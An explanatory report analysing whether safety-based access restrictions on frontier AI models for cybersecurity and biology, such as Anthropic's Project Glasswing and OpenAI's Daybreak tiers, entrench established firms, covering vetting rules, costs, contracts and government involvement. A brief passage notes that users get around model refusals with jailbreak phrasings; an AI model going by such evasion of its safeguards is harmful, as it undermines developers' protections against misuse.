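# Do safety-based restrictions on access to AI entrench established firms and institutions?

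## What does it mean to say that an AI access restriction entrenches incumbents?

An AI access restriction is a safety or security rule, set by a developer or a government, that limits who may use an AI model or one of its capabilities. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, as the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Such restrictions drew far more attention in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable at a given time, became better than almost any human at finding security flaws in software.

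Most such rules work through vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, in which the developer opens the capability only to applicants who pass checks on their identity, purpose or security. Critics object that the applicants who pass are mostly incumbents (firms and institutions already established in their market or field) and that this harms newcomers. They argue that the restriction entrenches incumbents, meaning that it strengthens their position against newcomers in a lasting way that merit, price or scale alone would not have.

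### Why developers hold a capability back

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Someone who finds one can report it for repair or use it to break in. Finding flaws is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that the same search can be used for protection or harm.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave selected organisations first use of the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that other developers,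 some perhaps less careful, would soon have models as good, so the makers of important software should find and repair their flaws before attackers had the same tool.

A developer might prefer to remove a model's dangerous capability and sell the rest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thinking on this. Researchers have not yet found a way to remove such a capability, and doing so may prevent too many good uses. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find phrasings that get around the refusals (jailbreaks). Limiting the capability to vetted users and uses gives attackers fewer opportunities to try them.

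Companies mix these methods. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026. It used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos but passed higher-risk requests on security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Ordinary customers therefore had most of the product. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved in April towards checking users more and limiting the model less.

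Vetting resembles the checks a bank makes before opening an account, according to the security researcher Graham Helton in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, because both require a real identity behind every account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has the usual rules on identity, purpose and security controls. Individuals show a government photo ID, and organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and in-house teams that mount practice attacks must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand. Security controls matter because anyone who steals a vetted user's account can use the capability it unlocks. Anthropic asks every organisation to use a second login factor and replace access keys frequently, and asks those doing riskier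 work to run background checks on staff and use devices the organisation controls. OpenAI has required individual members of its own scheme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Governments also restrict access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

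### Three markets

People who argue about entrenchment often have different victims in mind.

Some people who say restrictions entrench incumbents are concerned about smaller AI developers, which compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to build models. Their complaint is about rules and information as much as about models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret, that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

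Others mean incumbents among the firms that use AI or build products on it. For example, a security start-up may lack access to a restricted model that its larger competitor has. *Cut Off*, by Leicht, describes start-ups reading through Anthropic's list of partners in April and finding a few US corporations. The model's supplier may also compete in this market. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, competes with tools that other companies run on Anthropic's models.

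Access restrictions can also favour established institutions. A large bank, a hospital or a university has a legal department and a name that a reviewer recognises, whereas an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have neither. Universities do not necessarily benefit, however. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls them essentially unable to use state-of-the-art systems, although he is criticising closed laboratories in general, and safety rules explain at most part of this lack of access.

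A restriction can entrench incumbents in one of these markets and have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but both were launch partners for Mythos Preview, so that programme is a poor example of shutting out rival developers. Their inclusion does not address the start-ups' complaint. Anthropic is itself an established developer of models but a newcomer to much of the software business. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, predicts that model makers will try to replace software companies outright. If restrictions helped Anthropic do that, they would unseat incumbents in the software market while strengthening one in the market for models.

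### Four conditions

Unequal access is easy to find. To count as entrenchment, it has to satisfy all of the following:

1. Access follows size or standing more closely than it follows risk.
2. The gap in access gives those inside a real advantage.
3. The advantage lasts.
4. The advantage is larger than it would have been under the realistic alternative, which may be no release at all.

None of the four mentions motive, so a restriction can entrench incumbents even when everyone acts in good faith. Regulatory capture, by contrast, requires an industry to steer regulation towards its own interests.

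Size and risk are hard to separate because they are correlated. A bank that screens its staff and manages their laptops is probably a safer holder of an attack tool than a stranger with a new account, so a list full of large companies is weak evidence of entrenchment. Stronger evidence would be two applicants who pose equal risk but get different answers because one is bigger or better known. Some published criteria leave room for that. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among its criteria, along with the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. That last criterion measures benefit rather than risk. It may be a good reason to admit the maker of an operating system before a two-person consultancy, but being small does not make the consultancy more dangerous. The June order, by contrast, restricted access by nationality. It was about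 as severe as a restriction can be, but it did not sort customers by size.

Whether the gap gives an advantage depends on how much of the work needs the restricted capabilities. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026), an economic model of how AI suppliers might disadvantage their customers, defines two measures of the gap. The tier gap is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public one, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability. Partner exclusivity is the fraction of paying customers without access. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts the tier gap between 0.25 and 0.40 and exclusivity at about 0.95. (By his own definition, exclusivity should be nearer 1, since he counts about twelve partners and more than 300,000 business customers.) Both figures describe access and don't show whether anyone won a contract or repaired a product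 sooner. OpenAI says its intermediate level of access, which excludes the specialised cyber model, handles the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. If so, many firms outside the top tier are missing little that they need, though that doesn't apply to a firm whose business is selling simulated attacks.

Access restrictions could give some firms a lasting advantage even though each gap in access tends to be short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, sold Fable 5 to the public from 9 June, and by October let individual researchers apply for vetted use of its Mythos models. A firm with early access could win customers in those months and keep them after the gap closed. The gap could also keep reopening. Leicht expects start-ups and other outsiders to get full use of each model only when its successor is already restricted in the same way, so that they are always one generation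 behind even if no single restriction lasts long.

Arguments about entrenchment most often go wrong in choosing what to compare a restriction with. Critics tend to compare it with release to everyone on the same day. But Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so the realistic alternative may have been to give it to no outsider, or to wait for better safeguards. If the alternative was no release, an excluded firm has lost nothing it would otherwise have had, and it may gain from repairs to software that it shares with everyone else. However, its admitted competitor now has a tool that neither firm would have had, so the gap between them has grown. Defenders of restrictions who appeal to this alternative answer the complaint that outsiders are worse off, but not the complaint that they are falling behind. No release is not neutral among AI developers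 either, since the company that trained the model still has it.

The same comparison also depends on how quickly users can find substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares full restriction, controlled access, a head start for defenders and public release, and asks how long each group of users would need to find an adequate replacement for a withheld model. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign one. A law-abiding small firm can only use the foreign model. A restriction could therefore hold back the small firm for longer than the attacker, leaving newcomers at a disadvantage after most of the safety benefit had gone.

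### Safety, price, computing power and exclusivity

Newcomers would often be behind even without access restrictions. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the lead of established technology companies to their control of computing infrastructure, training data, models and the channels through which products reach customers. Safety rules did not create these advantages, and lifting such rules would not remove them.

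Price is the most obvious other reason a firm might lack access. Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they fed into Mythos Preview and $125 per million that it produced, once their free credits ran out. If a small firm passes the vetting but cannot afford these rates, the vetting is not what excludes it. At OpenAI, a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised security model, so a firm that can pay may still be refused for reasons other than price.

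Computing power is scarcer for frontier AI than for ordinary software. One more copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, whereas each extra user of a frontier model occupies chips that could serve someone else. Leicht treats this scarcity as a separate cause of selective access and expects it to get worse, because the newest models keep getting more expensive to run even as older capabilities become cheap.

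Commercial exclusivity is a separate issue. Brookings warns that model providers who build, buy or invest in applications compete with the start-ups that depend on them. Such a provider may gain from foreclosure, in which a supplier denies or degrades an input that its competitors need.

All of these look alike to an applicant who has been refused. They also overlap inside the company. A developer short of chips that limits an expensive model to a few dozen organisations reduces the risk of misuse, saves computing power and pleases some large customers, and even its engineers might struggle to say which consideration settled the decision. Besanson gives an example of how little outsiders can infer. Before one of Anthropic's releases in spring 2026, developers complained that the existing model, Opus 4.6, had become worse, and some guessed that the company had moved computing power to Mythos.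 Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists several innocent explanations, including limited capacity and a change in what users were asking for, and concludes that only a purpose-built audit that sent matched requests through different channels over time could distinguish them from deliberate degradation.

Sometimes a company's stated safety reason for a restriction and its commercial interest favor the same policy. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with building frontier language models. It said it worried that the model would speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected Anthropic did not want its model helping competitors. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could not see them at first, but the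 company later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety case, and that every resulting policy also happens to be good for its business. If that is right, there is little point in looking for the true motive, and it is better to study the rule's effects.

### The charge and the reply

Critics argue that the most valuable capabilities go first to organisations that a company or government already trusts, most of which are large. These organisations learn to use the new model, strengthen their products and win the customers who want the safest supplier, while everyone else waits for a weaker version. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that as access narrows, control over AI becomes concentrated in a few powerful companies and competition suffers. RUSI adds a procedural objection,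 asking who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those given less access.

Developers reply that a tool able to find flaws in every major operating system becomes a weapon once everyone has it. Because software is shared, when the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, even the smallest firm running that system becomes safer, with or without access to the model. Access can also widen as safeguards improve. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the aim as reaching defenders broadly while access grows with trust and validation. On this view, a developer that could not choose its users might well decide not to release the model at all.

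## Who gets restricted AI capabilities today, and who is left out?

In April 2026, about 50 organisations, all chosen by Anthropic, could use Claude Mythos Preview. By December, anyone who did security work and had a paid Claude account could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defence, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. Access has widened, as developers said it would, but Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the capabilities closest to offensive use for organisations, and the US government now helps choose who gets the least restricted capabilities.

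### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners. Nine are large technology or security companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks), one is a bank (JPMorganChase), and one is a non-profit that supports free software (the Linux Foundation). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, so members paid little or nothing at first. It also gave $4 million to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. People who maintain free software could request access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

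On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose them because a successful attack on any one's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

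Outsiders know only a few of the new participants. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who named Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined. A Netskope competitor still waiting for access could not learn from Anthropic which organisations had been admitted ahead of it, or why.

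Selection by reach, like OpenAI's criterion of strengthening the wider security ecosystem, measures the benefit of access rather than the risk of misuse, which separate security requirements are meant to cover. It favours large organisations even though size is not a stated criterion. Still, a tiny non-profit whose code is used in millions of programs would pass, and a big retailer might not. Selection by reach most reliably excludes start-ups, because they have few users yet, however careful they are.

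Anthropic itself did not think 200 members were enough. It estimated in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, Glasswing reached 0.2% of them. The company said general release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. In the meantime, it planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical free software and safety testers.

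In August Anthropic began selling Mythos 5's security findings without giving customers direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and paid their normal usage rates. They could not ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. The company also began working with security vendors to offer Mythos 5 through their products in the same way, and offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. In October, when it launched its Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source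 projects.

With scans like these, an ordinary company that just wants its software fixed has less reason to complain, but a firm that wants to test other people's systems or build its own security product needs access to the model itself.

### The Cyber Verification Program since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme under which its Opus and Sonnet models refused fewer requests from vetted security teams. The combined programme has three tiers. People outside these tiers use generally available models whose safeguards block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Those models still review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, so a developer who only wants to write safer software does not need vetting.

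The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers and people who hunt for flaws in return for rewards. It is not quite clear how much experience an individual needs. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's guide for applicants lists individual researchers without that condition, which a beginner could not yet meet.

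Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack code, and only organisations can have it. An established security firm needs one of four things in its own name:

- authority to issue the catalogue numbers (CVEs) by which the industry tracks flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
- recent public credit for finding a flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation.

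A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year. It must also publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The one-year rule is the clearest example of a condition that a firm can fail just by being new. It probably does some good, since a criminal group could quickly register a shell company. But it also excludes a firm that experienced testers founded less than a year ago, unless the firm has already been credited with finding a flaw or gained an accreditation. Red Team Access also has a limit that mainly affects big organisations. It covers at most 75 people per organisation, which a large bank would reach long before a consultancy would.

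Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems, and covers up to 25 people in each. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. A new applicant must prove this authorisation, not just that it runs critical infrastructure, and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members transfer into this tier, so its membership still reflects the choices Anthropic made in April and June, which were based largely on reach.

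Higher tiers have longer waits. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but is running late because of high demand, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier is granted that tier, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

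All three tiers include the newest models, which by early December meant Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. For small firms that pass the vetting, price is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in the spring.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attack tests and controlled research on vulnerabilities. Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to businesses that OpenAI approves. OpenAI says some individuals have Red as an exception, but individuals cannot apply for it.

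The tiers also differ in how recent their models are. At the end of November, they worked as follows for an approved user:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
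| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Only with a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but it will refuse the same security requests from them as from any other customer. Leicht predicted that outsiders would always be one generation behind, which fits this arrangement fairly well. It fits Anthropic's less well, since an individual with Defense Access gets the newest Mythos model, though with tighter limits on what it will do.

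The middle row of the table is the closest either programme comes to a test of whether access depends on standing or risk. A person with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra when working inside an organisation that has Red, and standard safeguards when working alone. OpenAI could defend that difference on grounds of risk, because an organisation's administrators control which staff use the tool and for what. Still, a skilled researcher can get fewer refusals by taking a job at a large firm, but not by proving skill or good character alone.

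### Firms that sell security

Neither company's basic approval lets a member use the model to serve customers. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service. A consultancy can apply if its own staff run Claude and hand over only finished, reviewed work. A software maker can apply if its product has a defensive purpose and customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Products in which customers write their own prompts are not yet eligible. OpenAI bars all customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers firms that want it to a separate partner programme.

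A start-up that sells an AI security assistant may care about this rule more than about any identity check. The rule applies to vendors of any size. But when Anthropic began working with vendors in August to build Mythos 5 into security tools, many of them were partners that already had products running on Claude. Others could register their interest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in the industry used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. If so, the AI companies influence which security firms do well each time they approve a product.

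### Biology and chemistry

The life sciences have the same dual-use problem, and both companies run access programmes for them. OpenAI's is built around a model called GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's generally available Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. *Expanding support for scientists*, published by Anthropic, explains that this left researchers in biology and chemistry with the older Opus class while the company and the US government set up a route to Mythos. By December, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic invites "researchers" to apply but describes those with access as vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether an unaffiliated biologist would qualify.

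Universities fare better under Anthropic's programs than in most other cases on record. Anthropic offers laboratories a plan with usage credits, but only a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a laboratory) or an equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution can qualify. No biotechnology start-up, however small, can get this plan. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in further credits for a project. Both are subsidies, and neither gives access to the blocked biology work.

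### Customers the government approves

Until June, the companies chose their own early customers. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, without naming them. OpenAI complied with the administration's request but objected to it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It considered the model below its own threshold for serious cyber risk and did not want government selection to become the long-term default.

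The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which Anthropic's record of the model's history describes as US organisations. Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards for the general public, stayed off until the Commerce Secretary lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. For several days, a few chosen organisations had the more dangerous model while everyone else had neither. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

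The June list lost its importance fairly soon. OpenAI had expected wider release within weeks, and by the end of November any individual with Daybreak Blue could use GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals than the public got. The government stayed involved for longer. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) was the first of the July reports that officials were dictating access, and it relied on two people familiar with the matter. Constantin connects the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle, and reports that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed official approval.

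The White House disputed this account. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the administration called participation voluntary. However, a government can choose a model's first customers without formally approving its release. Anthropic's later statements support at least part of the reporting. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with US government partners, and since October it has openly reviewed Specialized applicants with the government. Those statements concern Anthropic's most sensitive tier, so they do not show that officials choose customers for every new model.

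By September companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that gives members advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. Firms hoping to join had no list of requirements like Anthropic's for Red Team Access, which lets a rejected firm see which certificate it lacks.

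### How banks fared

Banks of very different sizes face the same attackers and often depend on the same suppliers, but JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* reported that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were also testing or examining Mythos, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told investors that his bank was working with a beta version. All five are among the largest banks in the United States.

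The largest banks also got the government's attention first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called them together to discuss the model. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, praised that meeting in a speech on 1 May, which *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes at length. She went on, "Banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model." Her statement only partly supports critics of selective access, because it means that large banks were worried too. Bowman promised that regulators would keep banks informed about the risks and refine their approach to cybersecurity, but she did not promise to get anyone access to the model.

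Foreign banks had a harder time getting access. Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, told American Banker in the spring that Anthropic was bringing in British banks. At the end of May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said they had still not worked out access. He argued that purely national arrangements could not work, since a successful attack on one country's banks would spread to others. Two weeks later the US order suspended Mythos 5 for every foreign national, and when access returned it went first to American organisations. Nationality mattered at least as much as size in determining which banks had access.

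Small American banks had to manage without the model. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, said that Bankwell could not match JPMorgan's spending on security and competed on the speed of its decisions instead. It was hiring security leaders who valued speed and trying AI tools where they fitted. He argued that when a tool can find flaws in three hours, a bank that can act in three hours has an advantage. Speed does help, but only once a bank has learned about the flaw, and an executive has good reason to sound calm in front of customers. Bijan Sanii, who runs the engineering firm Inetco, said that hundreds of fairly significant financial institutions were poorly protected and had no means of dealing with the threat.

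Hildebrand argued more convincingly that a bank is most exposed through the companies that process its accounts, run its digital banking and handle its loan applications. If those suppliers have access to Mythos and repair their products, every bank that uses them benefits. Some suppliers did get access. Broadridge, which sells technology to much of the financial industry, joined Glasswing in June to check its own systems. Sumeet Chabria of the consultancy ThoughtLinks advised banks outside the programme to make sure their suppliers were bound to send early warnings as well as patches. A small bank has less bargaining power to demand such terms, and Hildebrand said the industry's conversations with these suppliers had barely started.

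Under the October rules, a community bank with a security team can now apply directly for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Break-in tests are harder to arrange. A large bank with an in-house testing team can apply for Red Team Access itself, but a bank that hires outside testers must find a firm that has qualified and is also approved to work for clients. JPMorganChase transfers to the top tier because it is a Glasswing member.

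The routes to restricted cyber capabilities during 2026 compare as follows.

| Programme | Who may apply | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Do individuals qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October) | Anthropic chose members; open-source maintainers could apply | Anthropic, later with the US government | In outline | Open-source maintainers |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
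| Anthropic Red Team Access | Security-testing firms and in-house testing teams | Anthropic | Yes, including the evidence needed | No |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Anthropic with the US government | In outline | No |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | OpenAI | In outline | Yes |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | OpenAI | In outline | No, apart from a few exceptions |
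| GPT-5.6 Sol preview (June) | No known way to apply; about 20 customers | OpenAI with US government approval | No | None known |
| "Trusted partner" programme (reported in September) | Companies | US government | No | None known |

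## Why does vetting cost a small organisation more?

Anthropic charges nothing for vetting, according to Mondoo, a security vendor that passed it. The expense comes from getting ready to apply and setting up afterwards, and much of that work is the same whether an organisation has five employees or 5,000.

### From application to first use

A five-person software firm might want Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised attack tests, to test its own product. Someone first has to read the contract and fill in the form. The person who signs confirms that they checked the answers carefully, can bind the firm and have every internal approval they need. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the firm's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability.

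After approval, an administrator must still enable access for particular staff or projects, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The firm must also enforce single sign-on, a company-controlled login for all its tools, wherever it uses Daybreak Red. Programs can normally call GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, only from internet addresses the firm has registered in advance. OpenAI also advises the firm to name who will run the first task and who will review it, which could occupy two-fifths of this firm's staff.

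A firm of 5,000 goes through the same steps, but it probably already has a lawyer and single sign-on. It may also have already paid for the evidence it needs. Under Anthropic's rules for in-house testing teams, a listed company applying for Red Team Access can prove that it has a security programme by sending the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, which it has usually written anyway. A private start-up has to prove this another way, either by paying an outside auditor for one of two recognised security reports (ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II) or by running a paid reward scheme for reported flaws for at least 12 months.

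### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose, for illustration, that legal review, security controls and staff time cost $60,000. That is $12,000 per employee in the firm of five and $12 per employee in the firm of 5,000. If access were worth $1,000 a year per employee, the large firm would gain $5 million a year and readily apply, while the small one would gain $5,000 and not apply. A firm would need 60 employees to recover the cost within a year.

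In practice the large firm's bill would be higher, because some costs rise with the number of users. If each user needed $200 of extra equipment and checks, and the large firm enrolled 75 people, it would pay $75,000 in total, or $15 per employee. The small firm would pay $61,000, or $12,200 per employee, so the gap in cost per employee would hardly change.

Now suppose that the programme requires only an automated identity check, which costs $100 including the applicant's time. The small firm pays $20 a head and the large one 2 cents. The ratio is still a thousand to one, but $20 is unlikely to deter anyone. Whether vetting deters a firm depends on the total cost compared with the value of access, and a cheap check can make that cost trivial.

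Automating identity checks greatly reduces a small firm's vetting cost only where identity is most of what the programme asks about, as it is for an individual seeking Defense Access. If identity paperwork made up $10,000 of the original $60,000, automating it would still leave the small firm with a bill of $50,100. Automation also leaves some applicants waiting. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes automated identity checks for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases, which had taken several days by hand, were finished the same day. An applicant with unusual documents may well be among the rest.

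Some requirements are harder for large organisations to meet. A five-person firm has few systems to secure and can change all its logins in an afternoon. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived access keys even in its lowest tier, so a company with hundreds of automated programs that rely on them will have a lot of rebuilding to do. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain data about their use, unless they already have an exemption. A bank with strict rules about where its data goes may find this harder to accept than a start-up would. Subsidies can also help small firms, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* pledged $1 billion in September for cheaper access, training and support. But fixed costs of the kind in the example would still fall mainly on small firms.

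### What OpenAI's contract asks

Organisations that join OpenAI's programme accept an addendum to its ordinary services agreement. The August 2026 version contains an indemnity that looks alarming for a small firm. If someone uses the firm's approved login details in breach of the addendum and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the firm must cover those damages, without the ordinary limits on its liability.

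The indemnity changes less than it seems to, because indemnities were already exempt from the liability cap in OpenAI's ordinary agreement. The May 2025 version of that agreement caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) shows the exception for indemnities still in place in July. The addendum newly exempts OpenAI's own claims against the customer from the cap, for example over a false answer on the form.

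Unlimited liability puts more of a large bank's money at stake, but it could force a small firm to close. A firm with $200,000 cannot pay a $50 million claim, whereas a large bank would have to pay all of it. The small firm is also less likely to have insurance against such a claim, or a lawyer who can tell the founder how probable one is. The addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, so a thief with a stolen key could conceivably trigger the unlimited liability. Public bodies that cannot lawfully accept the indemnity are exempt.

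The suspension clause departs further from OpenAI's usual terms. Normally OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules or there is a security emergency. It must also make reasonable efforts to give notice, keep an emergency suspension narrow and restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. Under the addendum it may, in its sole discretion, take any action it considers necessary for its services or its business, and it need not refund the customer. A large company that loses one of its security tools can use others while it disputes the suspension. A small firm that has built its working methods around the model could miss deadlines and lose clients, even if the suspension was a mistake.

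The requirement for an administrator's approval burdens large organisations more. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. In a five-person firm the administrator is probably the founder, who can decide quickly. An engineer at a large bank may have to persuade several departments first.

OpenAI has since changed the title of the form that carried the addendum to *Request Daybreak Access*. According to its help pages, OpenAI still required an administrator and banned customer-facing use at the end of November. The indemnity and suspension clauses date from August, and OpenAI may have revised them since.

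### When the product is the service

The ban on customer-facing use is the term that hurts a security start-up most. It covers security services for outsiders and product features that pass other people's requests to the model. OpenAI's ordinary agreement, by contrast, expressly allows customers to offer the public applications built on its models.

A bank loses almost nothing from this ban, because it wants to test its own systems. A start-up that sells automated testing has little software of its own to protect and would get nearly all of the model's value from testing other people's. In the example above, its cost would stay at $60,000 while most of the benefit disappeared. A consultancy is in much the same position. OpenAI allows tests of someone else's system with the owner's explicit permission, but selling such tests appears to count as an outside service.

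OpenAI's alternative is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, whose launch ITPro reported in June. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts products that limit what customers can do and see, and services in which the vendor's own staff operate the model. An interested firm fills in a form, and OpenAI contacts it if the proposed use seems a good fit. The two companies then build the product and test it with its safeguards before launch. OpenAI does not guarantee a place, access to a model or a date, so a start-up cannot promise any of these to its own customers or investors.

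In August OpenAI listed 20 partners, including Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Nearly all are established vendors, although SpecterOps is a smaller specialist. The list leaves out unsuccessful applicants, and OpenAI may have found established vendors easier to work with at the start for ordinary technical reasons. Still, a new company that wants to sell a rival product has to ask for permission its competitors already have.

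Anthropic's separate approvals for client work are more predictable, but a small firm's account type can cause problems. On the Team plan, access covers every user and the firm cannot set aside part of the account for customer work, so it must not serve customers from that account until Anthropic has approved the service. A firm with an Enterprise or developer account can limit access to particular roles or workspaces.

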